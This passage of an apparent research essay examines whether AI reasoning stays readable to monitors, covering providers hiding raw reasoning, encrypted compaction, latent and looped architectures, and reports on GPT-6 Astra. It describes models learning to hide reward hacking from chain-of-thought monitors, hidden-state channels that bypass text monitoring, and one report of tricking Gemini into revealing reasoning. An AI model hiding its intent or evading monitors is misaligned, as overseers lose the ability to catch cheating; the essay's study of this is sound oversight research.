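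OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every span to include the provider's name and every failed call to have an error type. *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* marks both message fields "Opt-In", presumably because prompts often contain private data. A company can therefore follow the standard in full without storing any of its model's output text.

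If the company stores messages, each one consists of typed parts, such as text or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's Python code also defines a part for reasoning "received from the model", but an observability tool can only log what the provider sends.

Some products had no dedicated field for reasoning. In *Guidance Needed on Reasoning Models Integration for Phoenix*, a user of Arize Phoenix, a widely used tool for inspecting such records, described adding the reasoning as a custom field. Phoenix showed it only in the raw data, not in the formatted conversation, because the convention it follows had no such field. The user worked around this by logging the reasoning as a separate assistant message. Adapting the tool took a few lines of code, so switching in either direction takes very little work here.

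The table compares what a company can log when it runs an open model on its own servers with what it can log when it buys access to an OpenAI model.

| Part of the record | Open model on the company's servers | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model, delay, errors | Yes | Yes |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and final answer | Full text | Full text |
| Reasoning | Full text | Empty, or a summary |
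| Reasoning carried into the next request | Full text | An encrypted item or a reference number |

If the assistant wrote 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, the log for an OpenAI model would show a total of 6,200 tokens but contain the original text of only the answer. The provider bills for the reasoning as output.

### How providers came to withhold reasoning

OpenAI withheld raw reasoning from customers when it launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary, while programmers whose software called the model through the API paid for reasoning tokens they could not see. In the launch announcement, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as its reasons. It wanted to leave the reasoning untrained so that it would reflect what the model was actually thinking, and it did not want to show customers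 the unpolished text.

Competitors were more open for a while. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model and showed the model's full reasoning in January 2025, and Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. Even then, Anthropic warned that visible reasoning could help people get around a model's safeguards, and that a model might reason differently if it learned in training that its reasoning would be shown. With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic began to replace long reasoning with summaries, which it expected to need about 5 percent of the time. Willison was "frustrated" by the change.

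Google replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with summaries in its AI Studio the same month. Developers objected, and *Massive Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, drew at least 105 comments. One contributor reported finding many ways to trick Gemini into revealing the raw text anyway. Competition probably matters to all three companies, since a rival can train a cheaper model on another model's written reasoning.

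Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* reports that by 2026 none of the three gave developers raw reasoning tokens. Customers get the visible output, sometimes a summary, and encrypted data to send back with the next request. Mozilla.ai is building a competing open-source product, so it has an interest in making this complaint, but OpenAI's own guide confirms the description for OpenAI's models. The guide also warns that a model can use up a customer's token limit while still reasoning, and the customer then pays without receiving any visible text.

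Summaries are an unreliable substitute. In *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a contributor quotes the format for a reasoning item, which requires a list of summaries but allows the list to be empty. Customers of OpenAI's o3 model often received empty lists. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI staff first attributed this to a change in the model's behaviour, which they had reversed, and noted that it happened more in long conversations and when the model called tools before answering. Customers replied that the problem remained. Staff later described the omission as "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when a request included tools, and promised improvements that had already reached GPT-5. Agents need tools to run programs or change files, so summaries tended to be missing when customers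 had most reason to read them.

These customers complained, but their software kept running. One developer posted a logged response in *Reasoning no longer available in API responses?* in which the reasoning field is still present but contains an empty string. A dashboard that expects text can display an empty string without an error.

### Memory in a form customers cannot read

Long tasks have made customers' products depend on reasoning that the customers cannot see. An agent may take hundreds of actions, each in a new request, and it works better if it can remember why it took the earlier ones. To preserve this reasoning, OpenAI can either store it and let the customer refer to it by an ID, or return it in encrypted form for the customer to keep and send back.

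OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official test software, or harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

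OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between actions, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which condenses a long history. The score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48 percent. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

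ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. With one that let it carry forward notes of its choosing, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000. With one that preserved its opaque reasoning and used compaction, it scored 99.9 percent for $19,000. The model gained from remembering its reasoning, but nothing in the experiment suggests that encryption helped. A company running an open model could keep the same kind of memory as plain text, while an OpenAI customer can get it only in encrypted form. Judging by these results, a customer who insisted on a memory made only of visible notes would pay about 37 percent more for a much worse result. Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI's choice of interface imposes a similar tax on its customers.

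According to the OpenAI documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps the user's messages word for word but replaces the model's messages, tool calls and tool results, as well as its reasoning, with a single encrypted item. A customer who logged each step still has a record of the visible ones, but cannot check which of them the encrypted item preserves or whether it describes them correctly. If compaction loses an instruction that an agent found in a document, and the agent later deletes the wrong file as a result, the log will contain the instruction and the deletion but no evidence connecting them.

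The encrypted item probably contains text, since OpenAI writes in its benchmark post that "we summarize it and continue" when a conversation grows too long. But OpenAI also describes the item in its compaction guide as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and customers' software cannot tell what is inside. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway to many models that returns OpenAI's compacted history unchanged. If OpenAI put lists of internal numbers in the item instead of words, neither Vercel nor its customers would have to change any code, so latent reasoning could pass unnoticed through an interface that once delivered readable text.

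This arrangement creates lock-in without making the reasoning any more readable. OpenAI's models can reuse earlier reasoning only within one family, so even a move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 discards it. A customer who switches to another provider can hand over a plain-text account of the work so far, but Mozilla.ai points out that this reconstructs the model's reasoning state rather than transferring it. The longer the task, the more the customer loses by switching. These losses tie customers to a provider, but the provider can still change what the hidden state contains.

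### When the text stops informing its readers

Even a reader with full access to a model's reasoning may learn little from it. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 percent, so the model seems to have used the illegible passages. But when he sampled many answers to the same question, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right, so some of the illegible text may be a harmless leftover of training.

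The final answers showed no sign of this. A customer who sees only the answer, or a summary written by another model, cannot tell whether the reasoning was clear English or a jumble. In a milder case, ARC Prize, an outside tester, observed GPT-6 Astra inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the games. A patient reader could perhaps learn the shorthand.

A Google training run shows a subtler failure, in which the text remained readable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. Google looked for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as code that only satisfies the test. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with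 hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and their number had grown by the same 26 percent, the shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still wrote about most of its shortcuts but used fewer suspicious words, so a monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement as the behaviour got worse.

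Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the thoughts. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline. But this was one small run, and the measure of hacking relies on features of the solutions rather than a direct count of proven cheating.

Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a model that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Breaking the rule pays when

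G − p × F > H

In this simplified version, G is the reward for finishing the task by breaking the rule, H is the expected reward for respecting it, F is the penalty and p is the chance of detection. If G is 10, H is 4 and F is 20, breaking the rule has the higher expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 30 percent of violations. Baum argues that training can then favour motivated reasoning, in which the model comes up with justifications for the violation, even if nobody scores the reasoning directly. In Google's comparison run, this indirect pressure seemed much weaker than direct pressure over a short period, but a model trained much longer might behave differently.

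These results also give some support to the argument OpenAI made for hiding raw reasoning from customers when it launched o1. If customers could read every line, a company would be tempted to train away embarrassing or alarming thoughts, and the Google run suggests that the model might then keep the behaviour and stop mentioning it. Hiding the text removes one motive for training it to look good and may help keep it informative for the developer. The argument doesn't justify hiding the text from a trusted auditor.

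### Who benefits from a readable trace

Developers have a strong business reason to keep models' reasoning readable for themselves. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested a monitor that reads the reasoning of models such as o3-mini as they write code, and found that it can catch reward hacking far better than a monitor that sees only their actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could serve as the monitor. Catching reward hacking early saves money on training. The reasoning can also reveal a customer's attempt to misuse a model before the model visibly acts.

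When OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model at first became more capable and better behaved. With more training, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Training against the monitor benefits the developer at first but later makes the monitor ineffective, so the business value of readable reasoning protects it only if managers look far enough ahead.

Readable reasoning is also useful to people outside the laboratories, who can use it to help a developer understand its own product. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, testers went through 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why the two models had scored below 1 percent. The GPT-5.5 traces were presumably summaries or notes, given what OpenAI releases, but OpenAI credits the analysis with prompting the investigation that led it to the two settings.

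But customers have less and less of this value left to lose. In the previous section's example, a company that spends $1 billion a year on serving, and whose engineers rely on readable reasoning, would give up that reasoning if doing so cut its serving bill by at least 12 percent. Suppose customers could also read the reasoning, and would cut their spending enough to cost the company another $50 million a year if they lost access. The required saving would rise to 17 percent. If the company already withholds the reasoning from customers for other reasons, they have no access to lose, and the threshold falls back to 12 percent.

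Customers who want to read a model's full reasoning can run an open model and log it, although the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Customers who do this put a little pressure on the closed providers. OpenAI's improvements to its reasoning summaries suggest that complaints also have some effect. But the complaints are about what customers are shown, and a provider can satisfy them with better summaries even as the underlying reasoning becomes harder to follow.

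The remaining commercial protection therefore depends on a handful of developers. They can keep a model's reasoning readable because they choose the architecture and the training methods, and they have a reason to do so because they suffer when a model's cheating goes unnoticed. But they would also benefit from a design that reasons without words. Unless they let outsiders check the raw text, as some researchers now ask, customers will have to trust the developers' own account of which interest they put first.

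## Research models that reason without words

A developer has reason to give up readable reasoning only if another design offers enough in return. Since 2024, researchers have built language models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers, and by 2026 the best of them beat comparable ordinary models on some tests. Some designs feed a model's internal numbers back in as its next input, so the model doesn't have to put intermediate results into words. Others, like Ouro, are looped models. The two approaches differ greatly in how much reasoning they can hide.

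### Coconut: vectors in place of words

An ordinary model uses a list of thousands of numbers, called its final hidden state, to choose each token, and only the token goes into the next forward pass. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), roughly the size of one number in that list.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method developed at Meta called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into a mode where each final hidden state becomes the next input directly, without first being converted to a token. After a set number of these continuous thoughts, another marker switches the model back to ordinary text for the answer.

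Training begins with written solutions. The researchers replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts (vectors), then the second step, and so on until no written reasoning is left. They score the model only on the remaining text, so a vector need not mean what the deleted sentence meant.

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, already an old model, and got mixed results. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Coconut got 34.1 percent right, compared with 16.5 percent for a model that answered immediately and 42.9 percent for one that wrote out its reasoning. On ProsQA, where a model has to find a route through a web of invented categories, Coconut scored 97.0 percent and written reasoning 77.5 percent. Hao and colleagues suggest that a written step commits the model to one route, while a vector can keep several open. In one puzzle, they made the model put its next step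 into words early. After one continuous thought, the most likely branch had a probability of 33 percent. After two, a step on a different branch had a probability of 87 percent.

"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" tested whether its gains came from continuous thoughts, the vectors its models use in place of written reasoning steps. Models that went through the same staged training without these vectors still scored 95.5 percent on ProsQA, so most of the gain on that benchmark came from the training schedule. The vectors did help on GSM8K, where the same control reached only 21.6 percent.

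Later methods came closer to matching written reasoning. CODI trains a model to use vectors to reproduce the effect of its own written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) reports that a CODI model with 1 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 61.9 percent for a version that wrote out its calculations. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both methods on models of up to 4 billion parameters, which is still tiny by commercial standards.

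### Huginn, Ouro and Loopie: running the layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers encode the text, four layers form a loop, and two more turn the result into a prediction. The loop starts from random numbers, and on every round it receives its previous output and the encoded text. With 32 rounds, a token passes through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2), although the model stores only eight.

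Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds during training so that users could choose it later. Hard questions, such as those in GSM8K, benefited from more rounds than easy ones did. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that Huginn did much better on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning than when it relied on extra rounds. Probes of Huginn's internal numbers also found little sign of step-by-step reasoning, though they could not rule it out.

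Each extra round also brings less than the one before. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) fits the accuracy of small looped models with a simple formula:

accuracy = α × log(D) + β

D is the number of layers a token passes through, and α and β are constants for each kind of task. Every doubling of D adds the same number of points, so going from six rounds to twelve adds only as much as going from one to two. *Parcae* (2026) likewise finds that the benefit levels off when a user adds rounds to a finished model.

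ByteDance trained its Ouro models, which run the same layers four times, on 7.7 trillion tokens. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Loop the Loopies!* that such comparisons ignore training computation. Running the layers four times takes about four times as much of it, so the larger Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. By that standard, Ouro saves a lot of memory but not much computation.

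Gao and colleagues attempted the fairer comparison with Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters that uses 2 billion of them for each token. It runs each of its 27 layers twice before moving on to the next. They compared it with their own reproduction of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, and sized Loopie so that a training step took the same time on the same chips. They estimate that Loopie does 42 percent more arithmetic, but storing fewer layers frees memory, so each chip can work on larger batches and waste less time. Loopie performed worse than the Qwen reproduction for the first 600 billion tokens of training and better for the remaining 200 billion.

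Whether looping appears to help depends partly on what researchers hold equal. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compares much smaller models at equal theoretical computation. Looping made both dense and mixture-of-experts models worse, although a looped mixture-of-experts model still beat an ordinary dense one. The SMELT study, by contrast, found savings from looping in mixture-of-experts models. Looping seems likely to give well-designed models a modest advantage, and Gao and colleagues found the best return at two rounds.

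Loopie still reasons in words, and its developers used looping to strengthen that written reasoning. In the last stage of its training, it could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The finished model scored 92.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the reasoning version of the Qwen model scored 90.1 percent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Loopie scored 81.3 percent and the Qwen model 85.8 percent.

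### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine a token with a vector. Their model, developed largely at Microsoft, writes a token at every step as usual, but its next input also contains the final hidden state:

input = (W₁h) × σ(W₂e)

Here h is the previous final hidden state, e is the list of numbers that represents the new token, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is number by number, so the token controls how much of each number gets through.

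Passing a result from the last layer back to the first adds less than 1 percent to the computation in a forward pass and leaves the layout of the cache unchanged. Wang and colleagues changed two lines of the code that generates text, and their model runs on vLLM. Users still see ordinary text appear one token at a time, but the model depends less on that text because the result passed back doesn't have to appear in it.

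The team trained 1-billion-parameter models and compared them with ordinary transformers of the same size. The table gives their scores in percent after both kinds were trained to follow instructions. The full-bandwidth model processed each prompt twice before answering.

| | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining computation (ordinary 400-billion run = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
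| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 68.4 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The full-bandwidth model beat the longer ordinary run on three of the four tests while using 40 percent less pretraining computation. Some margins are small, and the longer run used a different batch size, which may have affected its scores. Still, the result is much stronger than Coconut's, because the feedback improved general-purpose models on several tasks without specially prepared reasoning data.

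Before instruction tuning, feedback often shortened the written reasoning too, as one would expect if the model now did some of its reasoning in the hidden state. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), by other researchers, extends the idea with a design that also sends results from inside the deeper layers at one token to shallower layers at the next.

### Counting the hidden steps

These designs differ widely in opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points. A rough version of this measure counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, uses it for Qwen3-235B, an ordinary model with 94 layers. Each layer has three such operations in its attention part and two in the rest, so one forward pass has 94 × 5, or 470. The figures of several thousand for Gemma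 are higher because they come from splitting each heavy operation into additions and multiplications of two numbers.

The table applies the same five operations per layer to the other designs. Its last row is a hypothetical version of Qwen3-235B with full-bandwidth feedback, which nobody has reported building.

| Model | Layers stored | Layer runs per token | Longest hidden chain, in heavy operations |
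|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 94 | 470 |
| Loopie, 20 billion parameters | 27 | 54 | 270 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 24 | 96 | 480 |
| Huginn, 32 rounds | 8 | 132 | 660 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 48 | 192 | 960 |
| Qwen3-235B with feedback, after 1,000 tokens | 94 | 94 | 470,000 |

Despite its loops, Loopie has a shorter hidden chain than a large ordinary model. Looping matters more in a model that is already deep. Redwood Research points out that just doubling the depth this way would equal years of growth in ordinary models. Feedback matters far more, because it lengthens the chain with every token.

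Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the difference in formulas that leave out constant factors. L is the number of layers, d the width, S the length of the text and K the number of continuous thoughts:

- **ordinary transformer:** L × (log S + log d)
- **recurrent network:** (L + S) × log d
- **continuous thoughts, as in Coconut:** K × L × (log S + log d)

A recurrent network passes information from token to token within a layer but never back to a lower layer, so the two lengths add. They multiply in Coconut, because it sends information back to the bottom of the stack after every thought. The third formula assumes that nobody can interpret the vectors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open question.

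A mixture-of-experts design may reduce depth. On Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic depth calculator, a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters but only 28 layers scored 4,096, while a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 11,268.

Wang and colleagues state that feedback adds no more than a constant factor to the depth of text generation. This is correct in their sense, since generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential forward passes with or without feedback. In an ordinary model, however, any chain of computation longer than 470 sequential operations must pass through a token. Feedback lets the chain bypass the tokens, so a monitor can read all 1,000 and still miss a chain that spans all the forward passes.

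### Passing internal states between models

AI agents working together usually send each other text. They could exchange vectors or cache contents instead, which would avoid translating results into words and back. Hao and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Chau Pham and others in which models debated through embeddings, the lists of numbers that normally represent tokens.

The effect on hidden depth depends on what the models exchange. If one copy of an ordinary transformer passes its KV cache to another, the second can continue as if it had processed the first one's text. This adds no depth, because only higher layers can use what a given layer stored. A monitor can still read the text behind the cache.

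If the first copy instead sends its final hidden state as an input, the second copy starts again at the bottom layer with a fully processed result. Ten such models in a row, each with 470 heavy operations, would form a chain of 4,700 operations with no readable messages. Redwood Research counts the whole chain as one computation. It also warns that its measure misses one worrying change, in which models that are already deeply recurrent switch from sending each other text to sending internal states.

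Lasting memory raises the same problem over a longer period. If a model can read stored vectors, process them and write new ones, each session can build on the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit on such a model's hidden depth in terms of its size and the length of its text.

### What has held these designs back

The main obstacle is training speed. A chip can train an ordinary transformer on all the tokens of a document at once. With feedback, it has to process them one at a time, because the first layer at each token needs the last layer's output from the previous token. A passage of 8,192 tokens would then take 8,192 sequential passes, and most of the chip would sit idle. Coconut's training has this problem on a small scale, since n continuous thoughts require n + 1 sequential forward passes.

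Wang and colleagues found an approximation. They run the whole passage once in the ordinary way, move every final hidden state one position to the right, and run the passage again with these states as extra input. Each pass still processes all the tokens in parallel. In their schedule that needs less computation, 75 percent of training used one pass, 22 percent used two and 3 percent used three. The average is 0.75 + 0.44 + 0.09, or 1.28 passes, so the method used 28 percent more computation instead of thousands of times as many sequential steps.

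Recurrence can also become unstable, because a small error grows if each step amplifies it. When Wang and colleagues trained with only one and two passes, their model broke down when the feedback ran longer than in training. Using three passes in 3 percent of the training batches kept it stable, even over 1,000 passes. They don't know why three passes are enough, and some schedules that used less compute failed. A developer could hardly risk a very expensive training run on a method that nobody has tried above 1 billion parameters.

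Looped models can still process all the tokens together, but every round takes time. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that looping multiplies both the delay before each token and the size of the cache. Depth also slows training. *13 Arguments* notes that developers rarely let a training run last more than about six months, and a deeper model processes fewer batches in that time. Full-bandwidth feedback largely avoids the delay for users because it reuses a vector that the model has already computed.

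The last obstacle is training data. People have written down vast numbers of arguments and calculations, but no comparable collection of useful vectors exists. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without gradually replacing written steps with vectors, it scored 14.4 percent on GSM8K, slightly below the model that didn't reason at all. Instruction tuning also undid much of the shortening of a full-bandwidth model's reasoning, an effect Wang and colleagues attribute to examples written by ordinary models.

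Most of the delay so far seems to come from technical difficulty rather than lock-in, because until 2026 there was little evidence of a better design to move to. Lock-in also contributes, since developers have chips suited to parallel work, training recipes tuned for transformers, and large stocks of written reasoning. These fit together much as typewriters and typists did in David's example.

The serving software adds little to this. Saved text is no longer enough to restore a conversation exactly, because the old cache also depended on the hidden states, but Wang and colleagues could rebuild it from the text with three parallel passes and an error of about 1.2 percent. Nobody has shown that the 40 percent saving in pretraining holds for a run costing $1 billion. If it did, it would be worth $400 million, twenty times the $20 million assumed earlier for rewriting serving software. Technical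 difficulties protect readable reasoning for now, but that protection would end once someone solved them.

### Why post-training changes the balance

After pretraining a model on existing text, developers post-train it, increasingly with reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes. Generating those answers is already sequential, so a recurrent design gives up much less parallel work there than in pretraining. *13 Arguments* estimates that laboratories used to use about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, but that xAI appeared to have used about equal amounts for its 2025 model Grok 4. As post-training's share grows, slower pretraining becomes a weaker reason to avoid a recurrent design.

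A developer can also pretrain an ordinary model and change it later. Wang and colleagues introduced feedback only in the last quarter of pretraining. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) describes adding loops to finished Qwen models with up to 30 billion parameters. The best trade-off came at twice the original computation, and gains levelled off beyond three times. On average, a looped model with 4 billion parameters outperformed an ordinary fine-tuned model with 8 billion. Looping doubled the smaller model's computation, so the approach probably saved more memory than computing time.

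A developer that has already spent billions on pretraining can therefore switch to the new design at low cost by using an existing model as the starting point.

However, after a model has written its answers in reinforcement learning, training software usually recalculates the probabilities of all their tokens in parallel. With feedback, each probability depends on a hidden state that depends on the one before, so an exact calculation has to go through the answer token by token. Wang and colleagues propose reusing the hidden states saved when the model wrote the answer, although these become outdated as training changes the model. They also propose approximating the states with a few parallel passes, and in their test the error stopped falling after about three. They have not yet tried either method in reinforcement learning.

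Training a model on its own attempts could also remove the influence of written examples, because the model would not need to imitate an ordinary transformer's full explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training might preserve the shorter reasoning. If so, developers would lose readable text at the stage where they most need to catch cheating.

### Whether monitors can follow latent reasoning

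Some oversight may still be possible when models don't reason in text. Ferreira and colleagues compared 1-billion-parameter models that reasoned in words, reasoned in vectors or answered immediately. They gave each model a question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1,020. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different one without it. A monitor was given only the run with the hint and had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer.

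One kind of monitor read the text, and another was a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a behaviour from a model's internal numbers. Ferreira and colleagues scored each by how often it ranked a case where the model relied on a hint above one where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In arithmetic, written reasoning often revealed when the model had relied on the hint. The model's final answer contradicted its last calculation in 79 percent of those cases and in only 4 percent of the others. The latent models did not write out their reasoning, but probes still worked well. On arithmetic problems from a new source, probes scored 0.91 for the model that wrote its reasoning and 0.87 and 0.85 for two latent models.

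Everyday questions were harder. On a new set, the probe scored 0.76 for written reasoning and 0.74 for the CODI model, but only 0.53, barely above chance, for SIM-CoT, the other latent model. SIM-CoT had a decoder trained to translate its vectors into text, but on the original set of everyday questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector.

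Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitoring depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in words. Their results support this for short problems and a known behaviour, but they had trained the probes on labelled examples of what they were looking for. An ordinary language model with no such training scored 0.87 on the new problems when asked to read the written arithmetic. There are no labelled examples of misconduct that nobody has anticipated, so a reader of plain text has a large advantage in detecting it.

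The experiment also did not test long plans or models under pressure to hide something. Redwood Research doubts that methods for inspecting a model's internal numbers will fully replace readable reasoning, and expects them to work less well as models grow. Customers would have even more trouble, because a probe needs access to those numbers, which closed providers do not give them.

### Forecasts of a switch

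*13 Arguments* sets out six reasons to expect a move to latent reasoning and seven to doubt it, and reaches no confident conclusion. It gives the price of a prediction market that the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger set up, "Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?", as 47 percent in 2025. For a system to count as reasoning in text, it must meet two conditions:

- No path of more than 100,000 heavy serial operations may avoid a categorical format that people can understand, such as tokens. The tokens do not have to describe the reasoning faithfully.
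- The system must use at least 1 million serial operations to generate its answer.

Qwen3-235B would reach the second threshold after about 2,130 tokens while staying far below the first. With full-bandwidth feedback, it would exceed the first threshold at its 213th token, even though it was still writing text. A looped model with twice Qwen's depth would have a hidden chain of 940 operations, well below the first threshold. The market could therefore resolve in favour of text even if models did much more of their reasoning between tokens.

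The post also cites a prediction market, set up by the researcher Leo Gao, that gave a 91 percent chance that transformers would still be the best language models by 2026. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning will stay readable, since looped and full-bandwidth models are transformers too.

Commenters on the post disagreed about what would decide whether developers switch to latent reasoning. One expected every company to adopt it once it was clearly more capable and its immediate behavioural problems were fixed. Another argued that readable reasoning itself makes models more capable, because a model or its developer can find a faulty step, correct it and train on the improved version. Losing that benefit would add to V, the loss a developer suffers from switching, so a new design would have to offer a larger gain to justify the switch.

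Both markets' prices predate the full-bandwidth results. The post argued against a switch on the grounds that small changes to the transformer had failed and nothing worked at scale. Wang and colleagues have since made a small change work at 1 billion parameters, which weakens the first point, but the second still applies to feedback designs. Looping, by contrast, is already used in models on sale. Redwood Research considers the public evidence on GPT-6 Astra consistent with greater hidden depth.

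## GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to release. That would mean Astra runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the report to an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". If the report is right, one of the most capable models in the world uses recurrent depth, and this is the closest case so far to a real-world test of whether the existing industry resists such a change.

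### From the report to the release

Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

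Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X the same day. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting weaker, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". People on both sides of this argument had signed the same warning, a 2025 position paper that asked developers to report changes in monitorability. Pachocki co-wrote it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

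Pachocki did not deny the looping. When Hashim's newsletter asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Two days after the report, OpenAI released the model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports a substantial fall in monitorability. Later publications have not settled the model's design. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing The Information.

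| Statement about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It runs some layers more than once per token | The Information's unnamed source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | The Information's report |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| It loops three or four times | A blogger's guess from that statement |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI's own tests |

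The guess comes from *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a blog post published the day after the report. Repeated layers count towards depth, so Pachocki's ratio allows for several loops if Astra stores fewer layers than GPT-4 did. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a figure.

Some press coverage overstated the change. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which both OpenAI and outside testers have read, although Kahn writes that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language. Kahn also cites savings of 50 to 90 percent in computing power, but comparisons on more equal terms, by Gao and colleagues and in the SMELT study, found far smaller gains.

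### What OpenAI's monitors could still see

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed Astra's lower monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch.

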